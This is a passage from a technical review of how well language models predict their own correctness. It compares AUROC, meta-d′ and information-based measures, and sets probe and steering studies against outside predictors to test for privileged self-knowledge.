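A model's AUROC can rise without the model getting better at judging itself. Cacioli found an AUROC of 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.771 for its successor, Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. Its confidence hardly fell on those it still got wrong, so the AUROC rose mainly because confident errors had become correct answers. The AUROC also rose between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, from 0.708 to 0.798, but average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81, which looks much more like better self-monitoring.

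Comparing models of different sizes raises the same difficulty. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked untuned Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.519 for the smallest model to 0.819 for the largest, but accuracy also rose, from 20% to 68%. The larger models might monitor themselves better, or their greater ability might make the monitoring easier.

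Signal detection theory explains how ability alone can have this effect. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, on average higher for positive sentences. The model answers "positive" if the evidence lies above a cut-off and "negative" if it lies below. Its ability is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

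d′ = z(share of positive sentences judged positive) − z(share of negative sentences judged positive)

This is ordinary, or type 1, d′, because it concerns the sentences and not the model's correctness. The model's best confidence rating is the distance of the evidence from the cut-off. When d′ is large, errors are rare and mostly come from evidence close to the cut-off, where confidence is low. When d′ is small, misleading evidence often lies well beyond the cut-off, so many errors come with high confidence even though the model is making the best use of the evidence it has.

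The effect is large. With bell curves of equal width and a cut-off midway between them, an observer that uses the evidence perfectly has an AUROC of about 0.66 if d′ is 1 and about 0.90 if d′ is 3. The observer judges its own answers equally well in both cases, so comparing the two AUROCs would be misleading.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that such an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the efficiency of the ratings:

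M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 3 but its ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, its M-ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the", and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the available evidence.

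Across models and tasks, AUROC rose with ability, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks, but the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. Servajean and Servajean still consider the M-ratio imperfect because it depends on assumptions about the bell curves and because researchers have recently questioned whether it is fully independent of ability.

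A more serious obstacle for research on P(IK) is that quiz questions do not fit the method. "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993?" does not offer two alternatives, so there is no type 1 d′ to divide by. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that if "correct" and "wrong" are treated as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio no longer compares confidence with anything independent. Dai and Wang report M-ratios for current models from 0.62 to 0.92, the latter for GPT-5.2, but they define both quantities in this way, so their ratios are poor evidence of how efficiently those models judge themselves.

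Cacioli proposes a different measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct when one knows only the success rate, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the 100-question example, H is 0.88 bits. Knowing which of predictor B's two groups a question is in reduces the uncertainty by 0.35 bits, so B scores 0.39. Predictor C gets the same score because this measure depends only on how a predictor sorts the questions. Predictor A scores 0.

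Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, which is available only after the model has answered. At temperature 1 on TriviaQA, the score was 0.300 for a version of Llama 3 that answered 48% of the questions correctly and 0.151 for Gemma 2, which answered 63% correctly. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points but Gemma's by 17.

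These results depend on correct marking. An earlier version of the study reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the model had given the right name within a longer sentence. With better marking, one model fell from first to third of four. Dividing by H also does not fully solve the problem of ability, because it adjusts for how often a model is right but not for how much evidence it had about its errors. In this study, meta-I and AUROC ranked the four models in the same order.

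For open questions, then, rankings of different models by self-prediction deserve some suspicion. The problem mostly disappears when two predictors, such as the model itself and an outside predictor, forecast the same model's answers to the same questions. Both are scored against the same successes and failures, so differences in ability at the task cannot explain why one does better.

### Good scores from fame alone

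The 100-question example leaves open how predictor B formed its two groups. The 60 questions could be about famous people and the 40 about obscure ones, and B could be a person who has never used the model and sorts the questions by the names in them. The ECE would still be 0, the AUROC 0.857 and the d′ 2.2. The correction for ability would not reveal this either, because it measures how informative the predictions are, not what they are based on.

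*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports something close to this pattern. Several language models rated their confidence on questions about well-known and little-known subjects, typically giving a 5 for well-known subjects and a 3 for little-known ones. Across all questions, confidence rose with the subject's fame, but this was entirely due to the difference between the two groups. Among the little-known subjects, confidence was somewhat higher when the model had known the fact in question beforehand, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

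Calculating AUROC separately for the famous and obscure questions would reveal B's method. B gives all 60 famous questions the same 0.95, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, and the same holds for the 40 obscure ones. But this check works only for cues the researcher has thought of. If B instead sorted questions by topic or length, dividing them by fame could leave much of its score intact.

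## Asking before the answer or after it

The evidence behind a model's confidence depends on when researchers ask for it. Before the model answers, a prediction of its correctness can be based on the question alone, for example on how famous the names in it are. Once there is an answer, the prediction can use that too, much as someone marking a quiz compares the answers with what they know.

For P(IK), a model might see only the question about the Lloyd Webber musical. It can use cues such as the question's difficulty and familiarity, along with any information the question activates in its hidden states, possibly including the title. For P(True), the model also sees a proposed answer and can check it against the question. If the proposed answer is *The Phantom of the Opera*, a model that has learned that this musical reached Broadway in 1988 can reject it even if it can't name the right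 one. The answer's wording is also evidence, since the model may assign it a high or low probability.

The two estimates can differ widely and both be right. Suppose the correct answer is *Sunset Boulevard*, and a model produces it in only 2 of 20 samples but always classifies it as correct when given it. The model's P(IK) should be 10%, and its P(True) for that answer should be close to 100%.

### The world or the model

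Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world, because it asks whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world". They describe P(IK) as a question about the model, because different models can answer different questions. Let s(a) be the probability that a model gives answer a, and let c(a) be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A perfectly informed predictor would then give

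P(True) for answer a = c(a)

P(IK) = Σ_a s(a) · c(a)

Unlike c(a), s(a) depends on which model answers the question. Switching to another model may therefore change the right P(IK), but it doesn't change the right P(True) for *Sunset Boulevard*.

This holds even when the model wrote the proposed answer itself, which it usually cannot tell. In the 2022 procedure, the researchers sampled an answer and pasted it into a new prompt. A model's hidden states at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so the same text produces the same states whoever wrote it. The model might still rate its own answers as more plausible than other people's, but plausibility is weak evidence of authorship because another model trained on similar text could easily have written the same answer.

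### How models judged their own answers in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues first replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" to see whether a model could judge each remaining option on its merits. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The researchers then tried a simpler prompt that gives a question and one proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A), so it needs no value head or fine-tuning.

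With no examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Putting 20 worked examples before the question improved calibration more than it improved this separation.

The model's judgments improved further when it saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The five "brainstormed ideas" are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The improvement was marked on tasks with short answers and smaller on programs and math word problems. Answers that the largest model gave more than a 50% chance of being correct were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.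 This difference grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that models were getting better at checking answers faster than they were getting better at producing them.

The five samples give information about the model by showing how its answers are spread, but anyone who reads them gets the same information. A reader who knew no American history could see that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once. Judging answers also seems to be a general skill. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's answers, larger models judged better, and smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. An accurate P(True) may therefore come from fact-checking that any able checker could do.

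### Probes on the question alone

A prediction made before there is an answer cannot come from checking that answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a prediction in the hidden states of six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and averaged the states separately for questions it got right (μ_true) and wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along it:

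w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The probe is so simple that about 160 questions were enough for robust results. The signal was weak in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

For comparison, the researchers trained an outside predictor for each model on the same record of right and wrong answers. Its only input was a numerical summary of each question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model. Both predictors were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

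| Test questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Models for which the probe did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 5 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

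On trivia, the outside predictor beat the probe for every model except the largest. The probe did better on most other subjects, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states hold information about the model's competence that the question's text does not. A more modest explanation is that the probe detects a sign of difficulty that carries over from trivia to other subjects, while the outside predictor learned signs specific to trivia. Among the birth-year questions one model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein got the highest scores, and a quizmaster would also have ranked them among the easiest.

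On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the probe was close to chance for several models, and training it on more TriviaQA questions did not help. The researchers suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on different internal signals. Another possible reason is that a model can retrieve the answer to a trivia question while reading it, whereas a word problem takes several steps that the model has not yet done. The 2022 value head also ranked these problems poorly when it was trained only on trivia.

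Asking before the answer thus rules out fact-checking as an explanation of accurate predictions, but leaves difficulty estimation. Asking afterwards allows both.

### When stated confidence forms

A model that states its confidence after answering could be repeating an estimate it had formed beforehand. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested where the stated number comes from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request. If it computed its confidence only when asked, changing its internal state at the line break should have no particular effect on the rating.

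The researchers changed the hidden states at chosen tokens by adding a vector that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence cases, a technique called activation steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final token before the rating also worked, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

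The researchers also blocked the connections that let the model use information from one token when processing another. Blocking the final token's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when asked. The interventions had only partial effects, so this is probably not the only way it produces a rating.

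Interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of how probable the answer's words had been together explained 10%, so the stored assessment was more than a record of those probabilities. The rating seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question, which makes it much closer to P(True) than to a delayed P(IK). Since the hidden states depend only on the text, the same answer pasted in by someone else would have produced the same assessment.

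A model's stated confidence does not always reflect the information in its hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Asking about a state can also change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest during conversations. The ratings followed the hidden states after the question much more closely than those before it, and even a question about the length of the last reply shifted the states. The study did not test confidence, and the stored assessment in Gemma existed before any request. But the result is a reason to measure hidden states both before and after the question.

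### Anticipating one's own answer

Someone can predict that they will answer correctly without knowing what they will answer. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue, for example, is often right that they know it but cannot yet produce it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested these two abilities separately in language models, using games that do not rely on self-reports.

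In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. If it can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should pass those on. Ackerman compared each model's choices with its results on an earlier test, controlling for the question's topic, its length and similar cues. Many of the models, released in 2024 and 2025, showed some of this ability, but the partial correlation never exceeded about 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

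In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test again and is told that its previous answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The prompt does not include the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Changing the prompt can by itself change the answer, so Ackerman also ran a control version in which the model was told that its previous response had been "lost in transmission", and counted only the changes beyond those in the control.

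*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, found that even the best models made only about a quarter of the extra answer changes that perfect anticipation would have produced. A model picking one of the four options at random would have changed its answer 75% of the time, and all the models changed theirs far less often.

Some of the changes look like anticipation. When GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to the option it had ranked second on the earlier test 57% of the time on science questions and 71% of the time on factual ones. Its probabilities also became more concentrated on one option, which would not happen if it were just adding noise to its choice. The probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 became more spread out, so added noise could explain their changes. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's answer is a separate skill from judging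 one's confidence, and a rarer one. An accurate P(IK) is therefore poor evidence that the model has already identified its answer.

### Silent and written attempts

A model may also work out an answer without writing it down and then predict whether it is correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to choose among four options, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 without stating it, and then give the answer if the rating exceeded a set threshold or output "5" to abstain if it did not. Abstention depended strongly on the threshold and on the confidence the model had shown when it answered the same question without the option to abstain.

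No one can see whether the model followed these steps in order. If it did, the task combines features of P(IK) and P(True), because the model has not yet committed to an answer but has possible answers to assess. The prompt lists all four.

In a related experiment without a stated threshold, steering Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer moved the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The same position had no influence on confidence ratings given after the answer. These results are compatible because a model deciding whether to answer has to use what is available at that token, while a later rating can use the finished answer. But the abstention result is weaker evidence about confidence than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers built the steering vector by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference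 was slight. Adding this vector could change the preference for abstaining directly, without changing any estimate of whether the answer is correct.

The distinction is even less clear for reasoning models. A prediction made just after the question is a P(IK). A prediction made after the reasoning but before the final answer also technically comes before the answer, but the reasoning often already contains it.

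In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues added worked solutions to GSM8K problems as hints after the question and measured P(IK) again. They had trained the predictor only on questions without hints. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of a correct solution. It was lower when the hint was one of the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, though such attempts still partly misled the predictor, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. This suggests that the model, when shown a solution, was in effect judging that solution.

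Later work on reasoning models fits this. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and again found confidence information at the line break after the answer. But disrupting that position alone had little effect, apparently because tokens throughout the written reasoning carried the same information. Ackerman found that models in thinking mode had usually settled on one option by the time they answered, which left little uncertainty to compare with their choices in the Delegate Game.

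Any reader of the working can judge it too, as did the separate model that Damani and colleagues trained on written solutions. A prediction made after the working is therefore open to the same doubt as P(True), even if it appears before the final answer. To test what a reasoning model can predict from the question alone, researchers have to take the prediction before any reasoning starts, including reasoning hidden from the user.

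## Comparing the model with an outside predictor

Even when a model predicts its own correctness before producing any reasoning or answer, an outsider might have made the same prediction by judging how hard the question is. To test this, researchers can record which questions a target model answers correctly, then train both the target and another model on the same part of that record to predict the target's successes. They then compare the two models' predictions on new questions. Both were trained on the same evidence about the target, so if the target predicts better, it may be using information about its own states that the other model lacks.

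Running the comparison in only one direction can mislead. If model A predicts its own successes better than model B does, A may have privileged access, or it may simply be the better predictor of anyone's successes. Researchers therefore also make B the target. With A→B for the score A gets when it predicts B's successes, the average self-advantage is

S = ½ · [(A→A + B→B) − (A→B + B→A)]

If A is better than B at prediction in general, this raises A→A and A→B by the same amount and cancels out. If B's successes are easier than A's for both models to predict, that cancels out too. The values of S below are calculated from the four scores, which the studies report separately.

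### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind this test in *Looking Inward*. They define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and cannot be derived from the training data. If a model's training feedback repeatedly marks its three-digit multiplications as wrong, the model can report that it is bad at multiplication without introspecting, because another model given the same feedback could conclude the same. Under their definition, a report counts as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data fails to report the same fact.

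Binder and colleagues studied how models predict their own behaviour in general, rather than their correctness. A model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue the text "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right reply is "u". They trained models on 30,000 examples of this kind from six collections of tasks and tested them on six others, without letting them write out any reasoning.

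Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which is generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time after training on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. On average, a model's accuracy on its own behaviour was nearly 15 percentage points higher than the other model's. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

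The advantage was small or absent in some cases. GPT-3.5 had a self-advantage of less than one point. Llama predicted whether it would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Models also failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

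Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, meaning that a model internally works out the next word it would produce and then reads off the requested property. This is feasible for one word but not for a whole story. Self-simulation would help less in predicting correctness. If a model arrives at *Sunset Boulevard*, the second letter follows from the title alone, but whether the title is the right answer depends on the history of musicals. The model could still use how strongly it favours the title as a sign that it is right, as Binder and colleagues suggest. But a large advantage in predicting letters doesn't imply an equally large one in predicting correctness.

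### What the outsider may spend

Song and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if no third party can do as well with equal or less computation, so outperforming one outside predictor is not enough. If a predictor ten times larger than the target model does equally well, it may have needed much more computation, and the target could still have privileged access. If the predictor is the same size and reads the question once, it uses a similar amount of computation, so an equal result counts against privileged access. An equal result from a smaller predictor is stronger evidence against it.

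It is less clear how to treat the computation used for training. To train an outsider on thousands of the target's past results, someone must first run the target thousands of times. Song and colleagues also restrict the comparison to third parties "without special knowledge of the situation", and a long record of the target's results may count as special knowledge. If it does, a target could do worse than a well-trained outsider and still meet their requirement. Beating one such outsider wouldn't establish that the target meets the requirement, because a different outsider might do better with the same amount of computation.

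In their own experiment, the target had no such record. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature setting was high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the other models, and neither group did better than chance. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence, which suggests that they judged the style of the text. But these models had not been trained to report their temperature, so the result is weak evidence about what they could do with training.

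### Two models with different training text

The Anthropic researchers who trained the value head in 2022 wanted to know whether P(IK) reflected what their model knew or how hard a question was in general. They used two models with the same architecture and 12 billion weights each. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality text collection, and model B on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict its own successes on TriviaQA.

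The models mostly got the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the questions that only one model answered correctly. In the test set, there were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B did.

| Disagreement questions | Average prediction by A | Average prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

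Each model gave higher predictions for the questions that it alone could answer. A shared sense of how hard each question is cannot produce this pattern, because both models would then give the higher average to the same group. But the effect was small. The averages differed by about 0.06, and even for questions it answered correctly, each model put its chances below 50% on average.

This comparison does not yet show privileged access, because each model had trained on its own record. A may have learned from its record that it does well on certain topics, and any outsider with that record could have learned the same. The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. In predicting A's successes, both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's successes, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. The results were similar on disagreement questions alone.

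The scores fit two accounts. In the first, B has an advantage in predicting itself and A has none. In the second, which is simpler, both models have the same self-advantage of about 0.013, and B is also better at prediction in general by about 0.013. These two effects would cancel out on A's successes and add up to the observed difference of 0.026 on B's. Four scores cannot establish that the second account is right, but they show that a tie in one direction is weak evidence that a model lacks access.

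The advantage could also come from the difference in training text. One model was trained on the other's whole collection plus additional web pages, so it may have more information about which topics those pages covered. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a fair outside predictor would also have the target's training data, but the other model was not trained on those pages.

### Larger models and records from many models

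Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on MMLU. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and tested it on about 3,500. Shown only the question, Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether its own answer would be right, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answer would be right.

These two figures are less informative than they look because Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done as well as either model. The table therefore gives the AUROCs for three pairs of models that saw only the question, with the Anthropic models for comparison.

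| Models A and B | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's A and B (2022) | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

The self-advantage is positive for every pair, but it may be noise. Qwen2.5-7B appears in two pairs, and its score for predicting itself was 0.730 in one and 0.719 in the other, a difference as large as most values of S. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, though their figures support "little" better than "no".

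In a test without any training, five models each predicted the correctness of all five models' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and its lowest score was for its own answers. The predictor's general capability mattered much more than whether it was predicting its own correctness.

Self-prediction compared less favourably when the predictors saw the answer as well as the question. Llama3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.788 on its own answers, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.875 on Llama's. Xiao and colleagues explain this by Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. But general superiority cancels out of S, and S is still negative for this pair, at about −0.017, and for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at −0.014. A plausible reason is that a model checking its own answer tends to have the same misconceptions that caused the error. If a model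 answers *The Phantom of the Opera* because it has learned the wrong date, the same wrong date will make the answer look right when it checks. Another model with different misconceptions is more likely to catch the mistake.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. This general predictor was given each answer and the name of the model that produced it. Its average AUROC across the eight targets was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on one target's record. The single-target predictors were also copies of Qwen3-8B, so for seven of the eight targets, both predictors were outside models.

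The single-target predictor was predicting its own correctness only when Qwen3-8B was the target. In that case it reached 0.835 after training on its own record alone and 0.867 after training on all eight. The gain came from the additional records rather than from an outside predictor, since the same model made both sets of predictions and could have used any access it had to itself both times. If training on seven other models' records helps a model predict its own correctness, much of what it learns must apply to all eight models.

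The results for Llama3-70B are stronger evidence against privileged access. After training on its own record, the model predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.788. The general predictor, which has about a ninth as many weights, reached 0.849 on the same model's answers. By the standard of Song and colleagues, this counts against privileged access because the general predictor was more reliable and needs less computation per prediction, though it was trained on more records.

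That result concerns P(True), because both predictors saw the answer. When Xiao and colleagues withheld the answer, the general predictor still beat the single-target predictors by about two percentage points of accuracy. They attribute this to the fact that different models tend to get the same questions right. They also removed the name of the answering model from a version that saw the question and only the letter of the chosen option. AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor needed little information about which model had answered.

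### How agreement can hide access

If models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, an outside model can predict the target's correctness well without any information specific to the target. Among the three models that Ashuach and colleagues compared, any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model's internal states, if they indicate whether it will answer a question correctly, are therefore also a good guide to whether the target will.

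Suppose two models, a target and an outsider, answer the same 100 questions, and on 80 of them both succeed or both fail. Each model predicts its own success from its own states and is right three times out of four, both on those 80 questions and on the other 20. The outsider knows nothing about the target, so it predicts the target's success by giving its prediction for itself.

| | Right on the 80 agreement questions | Right on the 20 disagreement questions | Right overall |
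|---|---|---|---|
| Target predicting itself | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Outsider using its prediction for itself | 60 | 5 | 65 |

Only the target has access to its own state, yet the two do equally well on four fifths of the questions, and the target leads by only ten points overall. If the outsider were also somewhat better at judging how hard a question is, it could easily match the target's overall score. A tie over all questions is therefore compatible with privileged access.

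To test whether this happens in practice, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a target model's answers were correct. For each target, one probe used the target's own states, and others used the states of the other models as they processed the same question. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

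Across all questions, a model's own states did not reliably predict its correctness better than another model's states did. Gemma's states had a small advantage in predicting Gemma on factual questions, but they were also the best outside source for predicting another model in seven of nine factual comparisons. This is probably because Gemma represented the questions better, which helped with every model it was used to predict. An advantage for only one of two models is therefore no more conclusive than a tie.

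The results changed when Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on disagreement questions. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the target's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another language model's states, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both target and outsider.

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
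|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 (not significant) | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 (not significant) | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 (not significant) |

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, every target's own states had a statistically significant advantage. When the experiment included only the three smaller models, the advantage was significant in all nine factual comparisons. It grew with depth, from close to zero in the early layers to reliably positive from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onward. Ashuach and colleagues think this pattern fits memory retrieval, which builds up as the model processes the question.

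They summarise the advantage as about 5%, a figure that is easy to misread. It is the share of the outside probe's remaining distance from a perfect score that the target's own states close:

share closed = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. The outside probe's distance from a perfect score is therefore 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.5, so its AUROC is about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe is about 0.53. The same calculation gives AUROCs between roughly 0.5 and 0.57 for the own-state probes of the three smaller models on the three factual collections. Even probes on the target's own states barely separated the disagreement questions it would answer correctly from those it would not. Results were somewhat better in the best layers, where Gemma's own probe reached about 0.56 on TriviaQA. Disagreement questions are hard to predict because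 they tend to be ones a model is unsure about, and its success on them is less stable.

In mathematics, the target's own states gave no advantage, and on GSM1K outside probes usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines whether a model will solve it, and that any model can represent this structure. Timing may also matter, as with the earlier probes on word problems, because these probes read the hidden states before the models wrote their solutions, which could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The GSM1K figures are less certain because any two of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

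### The outsider's handicap on disagreement questions

Restricting the test to disagreement questions creates a different problem, because on these questions the target fails whenever the outsider succeeds. Any sign of the outsider's own success therefore points to the wrong prediction about the target. In the example above, the outsider was right on only 5 of the 20 disagreement questions, which is worse than guessing.

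This handicap can make a target appear to have privileged access when it has none. Suppose the target in the example predicts its own success by coin toss. It will be right on about 50 of the 100 questions, compared with the outsider's 65. But on the 20 disagreement questions it will be right on about 10, twice as many as the outsider. Someone who looked only at those questions would conclude that the target had privileged access.

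Ashuach and colleagues did not retrain the probes on disagreement questions, because an outside probe could then have learned to detect the outsider's success and predict the opposite for the target. This avoids giving the outsider an artificial advantage, but the outside probe is still at a disadvantage. It has learned from all questions that the outsider's success is a sign of the target's, but it is scored only on the questions where this is false.

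They also consider whether disagreement questions might be harder and less like the rest. They argue that this would make all the probes worse to a similar degree, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the target's own probe kept an advantage. This argument does not rule out the handicap, which would produce the same pattern.

The coin-tossing target would lose clearly over all 100 questions, but in the experiments, the best outside probe led the target's own by at most 0.014 on the full factual collections. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the advantages on disagreement questions were not much larger.

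Even so, the handicap cannot explain the whole result. It arises only if the outsider's hidden states contain information about the outsider's own success that no model could infer from the question alone. The experiment tests for the same kind of information in the other model. An advantage on disagreement questions therefore suggests that at least one of the two models has it. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for every pair of the three smaller models. If only one of the three had such information, the other two should have shown no advantage when paired, so at least two probably have it, though the experiment does not establish that all three do.

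One of their comparisons avoids most of this problem. They also trained probes on an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. An embedding model doesn't answer questions, so it has no successes or failures of its own that could put it at a disadvantage. Over all questions, probes on the target's own states did slightly better than probes on the embedding model for factual questions and no better for mathematics. This matches the split between facts and mathematics on disagreement questions. But a model trained to compare texts may represent the facts in a question less fully than one trained to continue texts, which could explain the small difference.

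A cleaner test would select questions on which the target disagrees with one model and use a different model as the outsider. The outsider's own successes would then not determine which questions are selected, so there would be no reason to expect them to be systematically misleading about whether the target is correct.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

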